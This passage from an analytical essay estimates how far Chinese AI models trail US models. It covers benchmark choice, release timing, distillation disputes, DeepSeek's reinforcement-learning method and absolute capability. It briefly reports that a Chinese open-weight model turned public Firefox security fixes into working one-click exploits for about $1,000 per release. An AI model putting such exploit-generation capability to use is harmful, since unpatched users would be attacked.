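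The highest recent figure for the gap, up to nine months, is a forecast. Ahmed (2026) gave it on November 27 in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) had reported the day before that Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases, and that the company expected this to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all access to computing overseas. The longer wait alone would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to US models at release as the last one. A nine-month gap is therefore plausible, but the forecast depends on a loss of overseas computing that might not happen.

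Raschka's December 3 estimate is the most recent. It uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which keeps the same scale over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights on November 4. The leading American model on December 3, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

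### Why the numbers disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks, so estimates of three months and seven months can both be correct at the same time. Broad indexes typically show a lag of three to four months, while tests of cyber work and reasoning about photographs typically show six to seven. An average can hide these differences. In the early 2025 table, R1 trails on factual questions but not in mathematics.

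Developers also choose which results to publish and can tune a model to well-known tests. This makes any laboratory's models look better, including American ones, but it matters more for a follower whose reputation depends on matching a published score. Some benchmarks are also poor. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Epoch verified one of four newly graded benchmarks and found the other three flawed. For these reasons, tests by AISI and CAISI deserve more weight than a developer's own table, and their results are among the less favorable to Chinese models.

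Raschka measures the lag from public release dates and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 running internally two months before its release, the 93-day lag would become about five months. Chinese companies can hold models back too, but the ones that release their weights have less reason to, since they do so largely to get people to use their models early. The public lag is therefore more likely to understate the American lead than to overstate it.

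Using open-weight models to represent China introduces a different error, because a country's best open-weight model can trail its best model overall. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading US models by Raschka's count, nearly twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models are therefore a fair measure of China's position only while its best models are also open.

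### The dispute over distillation

A short lag could mean that Chinese laboratories are nearly as good as American ones, or that they are good at copying. In November 2026, US House committees found that Chinese developers had extracted much of their progress from US models. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, replied that distillation gives only limited help and that Chinese laboratories also innovate.

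A developer that uses distillation to train on the answers of a rival's model gets some of the benefit of the rival's computing power without buying it. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that broader use of distillation in China could therefore undercut the chip controls.

DeepSeek's own experiments support both sides up to a point. The V2.5 trial also brought a gain of 6.3 points in programming, so distillation clearly works, though the teacher there was DeepSeek's own. R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, is the best evidence for Chan. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions at the reasoning stage. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the right format. Each answer then got a score relative to its group:

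advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. This raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, which a company that could only copy would not have achieved.

DeepSeek disclosed that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not added such text on purpose. Almost any company that trains on recent web pages has this problem, which is very different from systematically collecting a competitor's outputs. However, Recorded Future found evidence that Chinese companies had broken foreign platforms' terms of service to distill those platforms' models.

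So Chan's account of R1's reasoning seems the better one. His account is harder to judge for 2026 models, because an experiment from early 2025 can't show how Moonshot or Z.ai trained theirs.

The future size of the lag depends partly on how much of China's progress derives from American models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate homegrown capability, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, from capability derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and help from US models. They want to know how the lag would change if American companies slowed down to work on safety. China would catch up in a few months if most of its progress is homegrown, but if most of it derives from American models, Chinese progress would slow too, and the lag might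 hardly shrink. Today's lag is the same in either case, so measuring it doesn't show which would happen.

### What the lag leaves out

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argues for judging the abilities of Chinese models in absolute terms. A lag measures only the gap between Chinese and American models. If both countries' models improve quickly, China can always stay six months behind and still acquire every dangerous ability that American models have, six months after they do.

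By Epoch's measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trailed US models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch also reported on October 29 that the model had turned public security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 per release. The fixes had not yet reached users, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. An American model could have done the same in the spring, but that does not make someone with an unpatched browser any safer. Because the model's weights are public, Z.ai cannot withdraw this capability.

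The lag is more useful for questions about competition, such as which company a customer will pay for the best model or whether one country's military could have a tool that the other lacks. But a six-month lag is a larger difference in ability when models are improving fast. If models improved half as fast, the same four-month lag would equal about 4 points on Epoch's scale instead of 8.

Being close to the frontier doesn't guarantee users either. SemiAnalysis observed that R1's high scores did not bring much economically valuable use. A lower price can attract users to a model that trails. According to Mozilla, on September 1, 2026, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index and cost 60 percent as much. Many businesses would accept that trade-off, particularly if they can also run the model on their own machines. RAND, an American research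 organization, has compiled data on the use of AI models in 135 countries. This is a more direct way to study China's reach than any benchmark, though a count of users doesn't show how much work they get done.
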